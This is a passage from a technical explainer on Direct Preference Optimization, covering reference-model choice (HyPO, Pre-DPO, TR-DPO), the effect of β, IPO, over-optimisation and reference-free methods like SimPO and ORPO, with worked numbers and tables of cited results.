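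Wills and colleagues connect DPO's loss to what they call the trained policy's contextual preference accuracy. This is the share of human judgements for which training has raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one, compared with the reference policy. An unchanged ratio counts as half. This is the same as ranking responses by implicit reward, so the 72% that Liu, Liu and Cohan found for Mistral-7B estimates this accuracy on held-out pairs.

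This accuracy falls short of its maximum by at most the square root of twice the excess loss, so a low excess loss guarantees that it is close to the maximum. In the example with three groups, a predictor that judges each pair separately can agree with 67% of judgements. A single set of scores can agree with at most 56%, because it must get at least one of the three majorities wrong. DPO agrees with 50% when the pairs are equally common.

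Contextual preference accuracy does not measure the policy's actual probabilities. A pair can count as correct even if the preferred response remains the less likely of the two, as it did for many of the pairs in the Mistral-7B test. A pair can also count as correct when both responses become less likely, as long as the preferred one loses proportionally less. The measure does not show where the lost probability goes, so a policy can score highly while most of what it writes resembles neither response in any pair.

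## Choosing the reference model, and whether to keep it fixed

Most developers use a frozen copy of the starting model as the reference, but the DPO loss can be computed with any model that assigns a probability to both responses. Alternatives include a stronger model, a model trained in an earlier run on the same pairs, and a copy that is updated along with the policy during training.

### The reference as a weight on each pair

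Written in terms of margins, the weight of a pair in the DPO gradient is

weight = σ( β × (reference margin − policy margin) )

The weight on a pair falls as the policy margin rises above the reference margin. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) describes the reference's contribution as a constant offset for each pair. DPO measures progress from this offset, which determines how long the pair continues to influence training but does not affect the direction of the update. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, therefore describe the reference as a "data weight adjuster".

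If the reference is a copy of the starting model, every pair has the same weight at the first step, whereas with any other reference the weights differ. If β is 0.1, a pair whose reference margin is 20 above the policy's starts with a weight of 0.88, and one whose reference margin is 20 below starts with a weight of 0.12. If β is 0.01, the same pairs start with weights of 0.55 and 0.45, so the choice of reference affects the initial weights much less.

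Developers can compute and store a fixed reference's margins before training, so even a very large model is practical as the reference. The reference can also use a different tokenizer from the policy, because the loss uses only the total log-probability of each response.

### Pairs on which the reference prefers the rejected response

Suppose a pair's reference margin is −40. Two 200-token responses have this margin if the chosen one's log-probability is lower by 0.2 per token on average. Suppose also that β is 0.1 and training has raised the policy margin to −10. The policy still makes the rejected response about 22,000 times as likely as the chosen one, but the pair's weight has already fallen to 0.05. With a reference margin of zero, the weight would be 0.73.

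| Policy margin | Weight with reference margin −40 | Weight with reference margin 0 |
|---|---|---|
| −40 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| −30 | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| −20 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| −10 | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.27 |

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, call this early fading "premature satisfaction". Their remedy, HyPO, replaces the reference margin with zero whenever it is negative and otherwise leaves DPO unchanged.

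Whether the fading is a fault depends on the aim. A weight of 0.05 means that the implicit reward predicts that 95% of labellers prefer the chosen response. If that is correct, the policy has reached the RLHF optimum for this pair and training should stop there, even though the policy still ranks the rejected response above the chosen one. HyPO does not aim for this optimum, and with the same labels it would move the policy margin to about +30.

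HyPO also changes the policy margin on pairs where labellers have no preference. If half the labels favour each response and the reference margin is −40, DPO leaves the policy margin at −40. HyPO moves it to −20, because it uses a reference margin of 0 for the labels that contradict the reference and +40 for those that agree with it.

Yang and colleagues derive almost the same loss by adding a constraint to RLHF that the policy must prefer the chosen response in every pair by some minimum margin. When the true rewards are unknown, as they usually are, their loss replaces the reference margin with a smooth maximum of that margin and the required minimum. Yuan and colleagues also give a smoothed version of HyPO, which is algebraically identical to this loss. Clipping the reference margin therefore adds to RLHF the requirement that the policy rank the chosen response higher.

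The change affects a large part of a typical dataset. Yuan and colleagues computed reference margins on UltraFeedback for three versions of Llama-3-8B. Each version ranked the rejected response above the chosen one in a large share of pairs, and the lowest share was about 45%. Liu and colleagues' two starting models did so in about 56% of held-out pairs.

To isolate the effect of clipping, Yuan and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B from the same fine-tuned checkpoint once with DPO and once with HyPO, changing only the loss. The DPO model gave the chosen response the higher probability in 55.9% of evaluation pairs, and the HyPO model did so in 60.4%. On AlpacaEval 2, the HyPO model's answers beat the DPO model's 56% of the time. Training took about seven hours with either loss.

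Their headline result is an average relative improvement of 41% over DPO, but clipping accounts for only part of it. For those runs they also used a better reference, trained with SimPO, a method that needs no reference of its own, and added 10 to the margin the policy had to reach. On the Llama-3 models, the full recipe beat DPO by an average of 8.9 points across the AlpacaEval scores. Clipping alone gave 4.7 of those points.

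The main risk with HyPO is that it gives more weight to mislabelled pairs. The first row of the table shows that, at the start of training, HyPO gives a pair with a reference margin of −40 almost twice its DPO weight. Some pairs have a very negative reference margin because the starting model has a bad habit that training should correct, and others because someone labelled them incorrectly. HyPO raises the weight of both kinds. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that it may amplify label noise, so developers should read a sample of the pairs with the most negative reference margins before using HyPO.

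### A stronger model as the reference

In theory, the best policy is the reference reweighted by the reward, wherever training starts, so a better reference should lead to a better policy. Liu and colleagues tested this by training two 7-billion-parameter models on UltraFeedback with three references each. They scored the results on the version of AlpacaEval 2 that corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. The table gives the best score across the values of β they tried.

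| Policy | Before training | Itself as reference | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 as reference | Llama-3-70B-Instruct as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 7.57 | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
| Tulu-2-7B | 8.50 | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

The two stronger reference models, Mistral and Llama, scored 20.55 and 34.40 themselves. Mistral-7B scored 4 points higher with the related Mistral model as its reference than with itself as the reference, but the much stronger Llama model gave no gain. The Mistral reference harmed Tulu-2-7B, which scored lower after training than before and degenerated at β of 0.1 or less.

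Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference must resemble the policy. Mistral-7B and its better reference come from the same base model, and Tulu-2-7B comes from Llama 2, a predecessor of Llama 3. The Mistral results fit this explanation well, but the Tulu results provide little support for it. Tulu-2-7B only loosely resembles Llama-3-70B, which has ten times as many parameters and a different tokeniser. Using Llama-3-70B as the reference also improved Tulu-2-7B's score by only 0.7 points over self-reference. Both scores came from single runs without error bars, and other researchers report standard errors of about 0.8 on this benchmark for similar models. With Llama 3 as its reference, Mistral-7B scored 13.3, 9.6, 11.0, 15.4 and 11.7 as β fell from 10 to 0.005, which suggests a good deal of noise.

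The best values of β point to another part of the explanation. With itself as the reference, each policy did best at a β of 0.01 or 0.02, but with its best stronger reference, each did best at 1.0. Yang and colleagues show that, as β grows, the DPO loss divided by β approaches

max( 0, reference margin − policy margin )

A pair then keeps its full weight until the policy margin reaches the reference margin, and has no weight afterwards. The loss already behaves much like this at a β of 1, where a policy margin 5 below the reference margin gives a weight of 0.99. Training therefore raises the policy's margins to the reference's and does little more.

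If so, the policy should end up about as good as the reference, provided it can reproduce those margins. Mistral-7B reached 20.25 with a reference that scored 20.55. Liu and colleagues also used their best DPO-trained Mistral-7B as the reference and restarted training from the original model. The reference scored 16.24 and the new policy 16.75, again at a β of 1. This could also explain why the 70-billion-parameter reference did not help Mistral-7B, which may be unable to imitate it. It doesn't explain why a Mistral model of the same size made Tulu-2-7B worse when used as its reference, so similarity between the policy and the reference may still matter.

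Later studies do not settle the question. Pan and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues both gained from better references, but all of these were closely related to the policy. A related reference is therefore the safer choice, but these results do not show that unrelated ones generally fail. Liu and colleagues propose measuring similarity by KL divergence, though they note that estimates of it vary widely because there are so many possible responses. A developer considering an unrelated reference can run a short trial at several values of β, starting near 1.

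### A reference trained on the same pairs

Pan and colleagues obtain a better reference without any outside model. Their method, Pre-DPO, first trains the starting model on the preference pairs with DPO or SimPO. It then uses that trained model as the reference for a second run, which begins again from the starting model with the same pairs.

The first run shows which pairs the model can learn. Suppose the starting model gives two pairs a margin of −10 each, and the first run moves one to +10 and the other to −15. With β at 0.1, the second run begins with a weight of 0.88 on the pair the model learned and 0.38 on the other. Pan and colleagues argue that this weighting directs training towards pairs that suit the model and away from those that are too hard or conflict with the rest.

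HyPO does nearly the opposite of Pre-DPO. It raises the weight of pairs on which the reference still prefers the rejected response, while Pre-DPO lowers the weight of pairs that the first run failed to learn. The case for HyPO is stronger if those pairs are correctly labelled and represent behaviour the developer needs to change, but the case for Pre-DPO is stronger if many are mislabelled. Yuan and colleagues combine the two ideas in their full recipe, which uses a trained reference's margin for the pairs it ranks correctly and a margin of zero for the others.

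Pan and colleagues tested Pre-DPO on base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, with both DPO and SimPO as the first stage. The length-controlled AlpacaEval score rose in all eight comparisons, by 2.5 points on average. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests that GPT-4 also judges, the score rose in seven of the eight. Since Pre-DPO trains twice, they also ran ordinary DPO for two passes over the data on the Llama models. Pre-DPO still scored higher, with 12.5 against 11.0 for the base model and 39.3 against 35.2 for the instruction-tuned model, so extra training alone does not explain the gain.

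Another experiment gives reason to be cautious about its size. Pan and colleagues randomly split UltraFeedback into halves A and B, trained a reference model on each, and then trained Qwen2.5-3B using each reference with each half.

| Training pairs | Starting model as reference | Reference trained on A | Reference trained on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half A | 11.6 | 13.9 | 12.9 |
| Half B | 13.9 | 13.8 | 14.1 |

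The Pre-DPO paper concludes that a reference works best on pairs it has already seen. The differences are in that direction, but on half B they are only 0.3 points. Ordinary DPO's scores differed by 2.3 points between two random halves of the same dataset, almost as much as the average gain from Pre-DPO. The consistent gains across eight comparisons are better evidence for the method than any single score.

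### A reference that follows the policy

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, update the reference during training, in a method they call TR-DPO. A soft update mixes the two models' parameters after every step:

new reference = α × policy + (1 − α) × old reference

A hard update copies the policy into the reference every τ steps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the method as available in TRL, a widely used training library. Its rationale for the updates is that the penalty for leaving a fixed reference grows as the policy improves, until it prevents further progress. In DPO, this happens through a fall in the pairs' weights, and a hard update resets each pair's weight to 0.5.

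Gorbatovski and colleagues also reset the reference model because DPO often lowers the probabilities of both responses in a pair, which moves probability to text outside the data. They suspect that this shift becomes hard to reverse once the weights are small, because the loss surface is then nearly flat, and that a reset lets training recover. In a small artificial task, repeated 100 times, DPO raised the probability of sequences outside the data, while TR-DPO lowered it.

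In the soft version, the settings they recommend leave the reference little influence. With α at 0.6, the reference moves 60% of the way to the policy at every step, so it trails by less than one step's worth of change. Every weight stays close to 0.5, and pairs rarely drop out. Pan and colleagues make the same point about frequent updates. The main limits on the policy are then the learning rate and the number of steps, so developers using soft updates need to watch training length more closely than in ordinary DPO.

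Gorbatovski and colleagues compared TR-DPO with DPO on dialogue and summarisation, using Pythia models of 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters and GPT-4 as judge. TR-DPO won more often than it lost in eight of twelve comparisons. It did best at 2.8 billion parameters, the size on which they had tuned α and τ. At 12 billion, it lost to DPO on summarisation with both kinds of update.

On AlpacaEval 2, the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B base model scored 27.3 with soft updates and 27.7 with hard ones, against 18.2 for DPO. However, that DPO score came from an earlier paper by another team. When Yuan and colleagues ran their own comparison on the same type of model, DPO scored 24.3 and TR-DPO scored 31.8, a gain of 7.5 points rather than 9.1 or 9.5. TR-DPO also beat DPO on both benchmarks for the other three models they tested, with length-controlled gains of 1.4 to 5.8 points.

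### What repeated resets add up to

Suppose a developer trains to the optimum, makes the resulting policy the new reference, and trains again with the same β. Write π₀ for the original reference. The first round gives a policy proportional to π₀·exp(r/β). The second multiplies this by exp(r/β) again, and after K rounds the result is

π_K(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x)·exp( K·r(x,y)/β )

This is the optimum of a single round with β divided by K. Three rounds with β = 0.3 therefore have the same target as one round with β = 0.1. In the earlier example, where the three responses have rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and β = 1, the probabilities change as follows.

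| Rounds | β for the same result in one round | Reward 0 | Reward 1 | Reward 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, see this as a reason to keep the original reference, even when training collects new responses in every round. They derive the formula for REBEL, a related method that learns from reward differences and uses the previous policy as its reference, and apply the same argument to DPO. With enough rounds, the policy puts all its probability on the single response with the highest reward. Expected reward still rises, so a developer who tracks only reward would not notice the loss of variety.

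The policy also stops reflecting how strongly people prefer one response to another. In the example, labellers prefer the third response to the second 73% of the time, but after three rounds the implicit reward measured against the original reference predicts 95%.

Kim and colleagues also show how to move the reference without this effect. Before each round, they subtract from the reward what the policy has already learned, β·log(π_k/π₀). The next optimum is then

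π_k·exp( r/β − log(π_k/π₀) ) = π₀·exp( r/β )

up to rescaling, which is the original target. This works when a reward model supplies numerical scores. DPO has only labels, and the equivalent correction to its loss simply restores the original reference. In their own experiments, Kim and colleagues treat the amount subtracted as an adjustable setting, because a partial correction can make training more stable.

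The formula assumes that every round reaches its optimum, but TR-DPO does not train to the optimum before each reset. At a batch size of 128, one pass through UltraFeedback takes about 480 steps, so a reset every 32 steps gives about 15 short rounds. The formula shows the direction in which these resets push the policy but overstates the distance. It also helps to interpret Pre-DPO, whose two rounds have a combined target of π₀·exp(r/β₁ + r/β₂). For the Qwen2.5-7B base model with DPO in both rounds, the best values of β₁ and β₂ were 0.005 and 0.2, equivalent to a single round with β at about 0.0049. The second round barely changed the target, so the gain of 2.6 points probably came from weighting the pairs differently.

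If resets only lowered the effective β, developers could simply choose a smaller β instead. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested whether resets do more than this, using Pythia-2.8B on dialogue. They trained DPO and TR-DPO at several values of β, measured each policy's KL divergence from the original model, and had GPT-4 rate the answers for qualities such as correctness and helpfulness. The two methods did about equally well close to the original model. Further away, DPO's ratings began to fall while TR-DPO's continued to rise, and TR-DPO reached a higher peak. Lowering β did not match this, so how a policy reaches a given distance from the original model seems to matter as well as the distance. The evidence comes from one small model and 150 provocative prompts.

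Gorbatovski and colleagues disagree with Kim and colleagues partly because they see the purpose of the reference differently. Kim and colleagues treat the distribution π₀·exp(r/β) as the goal, so they consider a method that overshoots it to have failed. Gorbatovski and colleagues treat distance from the starting model as harmless if quality improves. Their view is reasonable when the developer has a trustworthy measure of quality and uses it to decide when to stop training. A fixed reference is safer when variety matters, or when the labels are a poor guide far from the starting model, because it makes the intended limit on that distance explicit.

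A developer who updates the reference should keep a copy of the original, because measuring how far the policy has moved in total requires comparing it with that model. The standard training logs no longer show the total, since implicit rewards measured against the latest reference return to zero at every hard update.

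## Setting the strength of the reference, or training without one

Once a developer has chosen a reference, β determines how far training should move the policy from it. Many developers keep the original default of 0.1, although some models have done better with values five or ten times smaller. Other methods use no reference, so something else has to limit how far the policy moves.

### The target for a single pair

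Suppose a share p of judges prefers the chosen response in a pair. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, derive how likely the best policy makes each response relative to the other. Written with margins, their result is

policy margin = reference margin + log( p/(1−p) ) / β

DPO and RLHF share this target if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and training is exact. The judges' level of agreement sets the log-odds, and dividing by β turns them into a distance from the reference. For a pair with a reference margin of −40, the target policy margins are:

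| Judges who prefer the chosen response | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −36 | −32 | +0.5 |
| 90% | −18 | +4 | +180 |
| 99% | +6 | +52 | +420 |

With 90% agreement and β at 0.1, perfect training still leaves the rejected response about 66 million times as likely as the chosen one. The implicit reward still ranks the pair correctly, scoring the chosen response 2.2 higher, because it measures only the change from the reference. The chosen response becomes the more likely one only if β is below about 0.055, and at 0.01 the target makes it far more likely.

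A margin change of 220 is less extreme than it looks if training spreads it evenly. Over two responses of 200 tokens each, that is 0.55 per token, which makes each chosen token about 1.7 times as likely and each rejected token less likely by the same factor. But the loss does not require an even spread, because it contains only the totals for whole responses.

### Why the policy's own ranking stays low

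Chen and colleagues measured how often several models give the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. On the validation set of AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions with preference labels, Zephyr-7B and Tülu 2 7B, both trained with DPO, each did so in 42% of pairs. Length explains part of this result, since longer responses usually have a lower total log-probability and people often prefer them. Using the average log-probability per token instead raised the figures to 54% for Zephyr-7B and 53% for Tülu 2 7B.

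Chen and colleagues used the target formula to calculate the accuracy that perfect training would give with the judges' actual level of agreement. For Zephyr, the result was between 90% and 100%, depending on β. The reference therefore prevents a perfect score at some settings, but real training stops well short of the targets.

To see where it stops, they trained GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's dialogue data. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs the model initially misranked when the validation loss was at its lowest. Most of the fall in the loss came from widening the margin on pairs the model already ranked correctly.

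They also prove that a misranked pair with a reference margin of −c reverses its order only once its loss falls to −log σ(βc). For c = 40, that threshold is 0.018 at a β of 0.1 and 0.51 at a β of 0.01. Every pair starts at a loss of 0.69, so the smaller β needs only a modest improvement. At a β of 0.1, the loss would have to fall well below 0.105, its value when the model gives the chosen response a 90% probability of being preferred.

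The hardest pairs to correct had much longer responses. This fits the formula, because small differences per token add up to large reference margins in long responses. A β that works for one-paragraph answers may therefore leave many pairs of long answers in the wrong order.

### A sweep over β

In their study of reference policies, Liu and colleagues varied β for Mistral-7B and Tulu-2-7B on UltraFeedback, using each starting model as its own reference. The scores below are from length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. "Reward" and "policy" are the shares of held-out pairs that the implicit reward and the policy's own probabilities rank correctly.

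| β | Mistral: score | Reward | Policy | Tulu: score | Reward | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.57 | – | 44% | 8.50 | – | 44% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 72% | 50% | 9.38 | 77% | 46% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 74% | 51% | 9.96 | 78% | 48% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 75% | 54% | 10.46 | 77% | 54% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 75% | 61% | 7.86 | 76% | 61% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 77% | 70% | Degenerate | 75% | 68% |

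Mistral did best at a reference strength of 0.01, although it scored almost the same at 0.02, and Tulu did best at 0.02. Zephyr and Tülu 2 had started from the same two models but used 0.1. A smaller model, Qwen2-1.5B, also did best at 0.02. At 0.1 it scored 4.75, slightly below its 4.82 before training.

Neither kind of ranking accuracy would have helped a developer find these values. Reward accuracy hardly changes with β. Policy accuracy rises steadily as β falls, as the target formula predicts. It is highest at β = 0.005, where Mistral's score drops by almost four points and Tulu's output breaks down. The safe range is also narrow, since halving β from its best value put Tulu below its starting score.

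Liu and colleagues looked for the cause in individual tokens. On average, DPO changed the probabilities of most tokens only slightly but changed those of a small group a great deal. This group grew as β fell. Among tokens that appeared at least 100 times, DPO lowered the probability of the end-of-sequence token most. A model that gives this token less probability writes longer responses. At a β of 0.01, Mistral's answers were 75% longer than before training. A change of −10 in a token's log-probability makes it about 22,000 times less likely, and a constraint on the whole response does little to stop such a change at one position.

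Later work has not replaced 0.1 with another universal value. In the Pre-DPO experiments, the best first-stage β for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.005, the value at which Tulu broke down. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) treats the penalty's strength as adjustable during training. A developer using a fixed β could reasonably search from 0.1 down to 0.005, with a separate judgement of sampled responses and their length at each value. This range changes with stronger references, for which the best values were near 1.

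### When the judges all agree

The target formula has no finite value when p is 1, because the log-odds are infinite. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) make this their main objection to DPO in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. If every judge prefers one response to the other, the best policy never produces the losing response, whatever the value of β. The closer the preferences are to unanimous, the less the KL penalty restrains the policy.

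This can happen even when people's real preferences are not unanimous. If 80% of people prefer one response and a dataset records three independent judgements of the pair, all three will favour that response about half the time. Datasets usually record only one label per pair, in which case the recorded preference is always unanimous, and a rejected response that appears only once has lost its only comparison.

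Azar and colleagues showed this with three possible responses. Their data had one comparison for each pair, and the comparisons ranked the responses in a consistent order. They trained a small policy for 18,000 steps at several strengths of regularisation, with ten runs at each strength. In every run, DPO ended with nearly all the probability on the top-ranked response.

They also explain why RLHF may be less affected. Its reward model would need infinite scores to fit unanimous labels exactly, but developers regularise it and stop its training early, so the scores stay moderate. The policy then optimises a finite reward against the KL penalty. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit, so it lacks this accidental protection.

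The objection concerns the end point of unlimited training, and real runs stop long before that. It is therefore consistent with the sweep, where β clearly mattered even though each pair had one label. In a real run, β determines how quickly a pair loses its influence. The weight of a pair falls to 0.1 once the policy margin has risen by 2.2/β, which is 22 at a β of 0.1 and 220 at a β of 0.01. So β restrains the policy in practice, along with the learning rate and the number of steps.

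### IPO

As an alternative, Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimisation (IPO). RLHF and DPO maximise a quantity based on log-odds, in which an increase in preference from 99% to 99.9% counts as much as one from 50% to 91%. IPO instead maximises the probability that judges prefer the policy's response to one from the distribution that produced the data, minus β times the KL divergence from the reference. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the penalty always has some effect.

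For a labelled pair, the loss is

( policy margin − reference margin − 1/(2β) )²

The derivation counts each comparison twice, once in each direction, with a target change in margin of 1/β when the label is 1 and zero when the label is 0. The sum of the two squared errors is smallest when the change is halfway between these targets, at 1/(2β).

DPO keeps raising the margin of a single-label pair throughout training. IPO raises the margin to a fixed distance above the reference margin and lowers it if it goes further. If several judges label the same pair and the policy can fit that pair independently of the others, IPO's average target for the change in margin from the reference is (p − 0.5)/β, where p is the share of judges who prefer the first response to the second.

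| Judges who prefer the chosen response | DPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, β = 0.1 | DPO, β = 0.01 | IPO, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +4 | +1 | +41 | +10 |
| 90% | +22 | +4 | +220 | +40 |
| 100% | No limit | +5 | No limit | +50 |

A developer who switches from DPO to IPO with the same β therefore cannot expect a similar model. DPO's target change is about four times as large as IPO's even when preferences are almost evenly split. Chen and colleagues note that IPO can also leave pairs in the wrong order. At a β of 0.1, this happens whenever the reference margin is below −5.

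IPO's objective makes sense without the Bradley–Terry assumption, but it still gives each response a single score, its average chance of winning. In the earlier example with three groups of labellers whose majorities form a cycle, every response wins half its comparisons on average. With uniform sampling, IPO therefore leaves the reference unchanged.

*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO, like DPO, controls only the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses, not the probabilities themselves. Suppose the reference gives the chosen and rejected responses log-probabilities of −40 and −35. With β at 0.1, IPO's target is for the policy to give both responses the same log-probability. Giving both −38 or both −90 meets this target equally well, although the second policy is far less likely to produce either one.

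Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on small artificial problems with three or four possible responses, and left language models to later work. IPO has stayed in use. For example, *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) bases one of its training methods on IPO and gives IPO's bounded preferences as a reason to expect less over-optimisation than with DPO.

### What happens further from the reference

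Bounded targets have not eliminated over-optimisation, in which a model's responses get worse while its training objective continues to improve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) compares DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related method, on models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. All three methods over-optimised, and the pattern was consistent across different distances from the reference. IPO probably did so because it does not control the probabilities themselves.

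*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation* describes quality as typically rising and then falling as KL divergence from the reference increases. Chen and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Pythia-2.8B, although they measured distance by the change in the model's parameters. They had GPT-4 judge 500 responses at points during one pass through the data. The win rate and the policy's ranking accuracy rose together at first, but later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising.

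The loss on held-out pairs was still falling at that point, so a developer who stopped at the lowest validation loss would have stopped too late. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, also warn against using validation loss to decide when to stop, because it only loosely tracks the quality of what the model generates. Liu and colleagues chose their checkpoints by validation loss, so their best values of β might have been different under another stopping rule.

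Barla and colleagues trace the problem to the way DPO and RLHF treat uncertain estimates. Suppose response A's estimated quality is slightly higher than response B's, but much less certain. Both methods favour A, although B is the safer choice. Among thousands of poorly measured responses, some will look excellent by chance, and optimisation will favour them.

Changing β cannot fully correct this. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) constructs a problem in which a small β makes DPO over-optimise and a large β keeps the policy too far from the best one. Its remedy, χPO, adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. The implicit reward then includes the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's, as well as the logarithm of that ratio. A response that becomes 1,000 times as likely has a log-ratio of only 6.9, but the added term is 1,000, so large increases in probability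 require a much larger reward. Another remedy, which *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) lists as DPO+SFT, adds a supervised term that raises the probability of the chosen responses.

Both have a proof that the trained policy does nearly as well as any policy the data cover well. DPO has such a guarantee only if the data cover every policy it might learn. But Barla and colleagues point out that the proofs hold only if the reference, or some other available model, matches the source of the responses. UltraFeedback does not meet this condition because its responses come from many models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities are not public.

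Barla and colleagues avoid the condition with a method called PEPO, which splits the pairs into separate subsets and trains a small add-on to the same language model on each. During generation, a response counts as likely only if every version of the model assigns it a high probability, so one version's overestimate has little effect. PEPO beat DPO on three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and also did well on Yi-34B. Generating text takes more computation because each response requires several versions, and exact sampling takes longer when they disagree. The proof also assumes that training can set each response's probability separately, which no language model allows.

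### What no reference means

Developers can remove the reference from the DPO loss by deleting its margin. The remaining loss, −log σ( β × policy margin ), is what DPO would use if the reference gave every response the same probability, since every reference margin would then be zero. For N possible responses, the KL divergence from such a uniform reference is

KL( π ‖ uniform ) = log N − H(π)

where H(π) is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. Substituting this into the RLHF objective gives

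maximise E[ r(x,y) ] + β·H(π) − β·log N

The last term is a constant, so the penalty for leaving the reference becomes a bonus for entropy. The resulting objective is known as maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues prove the equivalence by repeating the DPO derivation with this objective.

A uniform reference describes language poorly because it gives a string of random tokens the same probability as a good answer. Since there are far more long strings than short ones, it also puts nearly all its probability on very long responses. Training still starts from the fine-tuned model, so that model affects the result, but the objective no longer penalises moving away from it.

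Liu and colleagues tested how much this hurts performance by training Mistral-7B with three versions of the loss, each at its best β. The third version keeps the fine-tuned model as the reference but doesn't give it the prompt, so a response is rewarded for being more likely with the prompt than without it.

| Reference | Best β | AlpacaEval 2 score | Policy ranking accuracy | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
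| Before training | – | 7.57 | 44% | 205 |
| Starting model (DPO) | 0.01 | 16.25 | 61% | 359 |
| None | 100 | 12.84 | 70% | 745 |
| Starting model without the prompt | 0.01 | 13.63 | 60% | 389 |

The model trained without a reference ranked the most pairs correctly, but its answers were twice as long as DPO's and it scored 3.4 points lower. It gave the end-of-sequence token more extreme probabilities but distinguished less between the ends of chosen and rejected responses. Using the reference without the prompt kept the length close to DPO's but recovered less than one of the 3.4 points. Each result comes from a single model and training set.

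The best β without a reference was 10,000 times DPO's. Liu and colleagues suggest that the stronger entropy bonus helps prevent degeneration. The target formula explains the large β more directly. At a β of 100, a pair with 90% agreement has a target margin of only 0.02, so training pushes the chosen response just ahead of the rejected one and then stops. With a small β and no reference, training would keep pushing them apart.

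### SimPO, ORPO and CPO

The best-known methods without a reference all add something to this bare loss. SLiC-HF, a contemporary of DPO according to Liu and colleagues' 2025 survey, already had two common additions, a fixed margin and a supervised term.

| Method | What it compares between the two responses | What takes the reference's place |
|---|---|---|
| SLiC-HF | Total log-probability | A fixed margin, and supervised training on a good response |
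| CPO | Total log-probability | Supervised training on the chosen response |
| ORPO | Odds, the probability of a response divided by the probability of not producing it | Supervised training on the chosen response |
| SimPO | Average log-probability per token | Division by length, and a fixed target margin γ |

In CPO and ORPO, the supervised term keeps the probability of the chosen responses from falling, which the comparison term alone does not do. It trains the policy to imitate whoever wrote those responses rather than to stay close to the starting model. This helps if the writers were better than the starting model, but it does harm if the chosen responses were only the less bad of two.

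SimPO has no supervised term. Its loss is

−log σ( β × (average log-probability of chosen − average log-probability of rejected) − γ )

Dividing a response's log-probability by its length partly replaces the reference, because both correct for length. Suppose a chosen response has 400 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.9, and a rejected one has 100 tokens with an average of −1. Their totals are −360 and −100, so a loss based on totals treats the pair as badly misranked, mainly because of length. The averages put the chosen response slightly ahead. DPO doesn't need to divide by length for this purpose, because it subtracts the reference's log-probability, which is also lower for the longer response, so the effect of length largely cancels.

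SimPO replaces the reference margin with a constant, γ. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, argue that this works because reference margins vary little. In a DPO run with Pythia-1B, the average margin of each batch stayed within a narrow range. But batch averages hide the differences between pairs, which are what a real reference contributes. With a positive γ, SimPO treats every pair as if the reference already preferred the chosen response by the same amount, whereas real references often rank the rejected response higher.

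Çağatan and Akgün derive SimPO's core from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. They add the division by length and the margin afterwards as practical corrections, so the theory does not explain the two parts that distinguish SimPO from the bare loss. They describe SimPO as CPO with per-token averages and no supervised term.

Comparisons with DPO depend heavily on how well its β was tuned. The ORPO paper reported better results than Zephyr, which was trained using DPO with β at 0.1 and scored 13.4 on AlpacaEval 2 in Liu and colleagues' evaluation. ORPO scored 14.7 in a comparable setting, but DPO with β at 0.01 scored 16.25 from the same starting model. Dropping the reference also saves little if its log-probabilities are already stored.

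### Entropy in place of the KL penalty

SimPO works well on fixed datasets, so Çağatan and Akgün asked whether its entropy objective would also work in RLHF, where the policy generates new responses during training. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using a separate reward model. They compared the usual KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which they divided by response length so that the policy could not increase it just by writing longer summaries.

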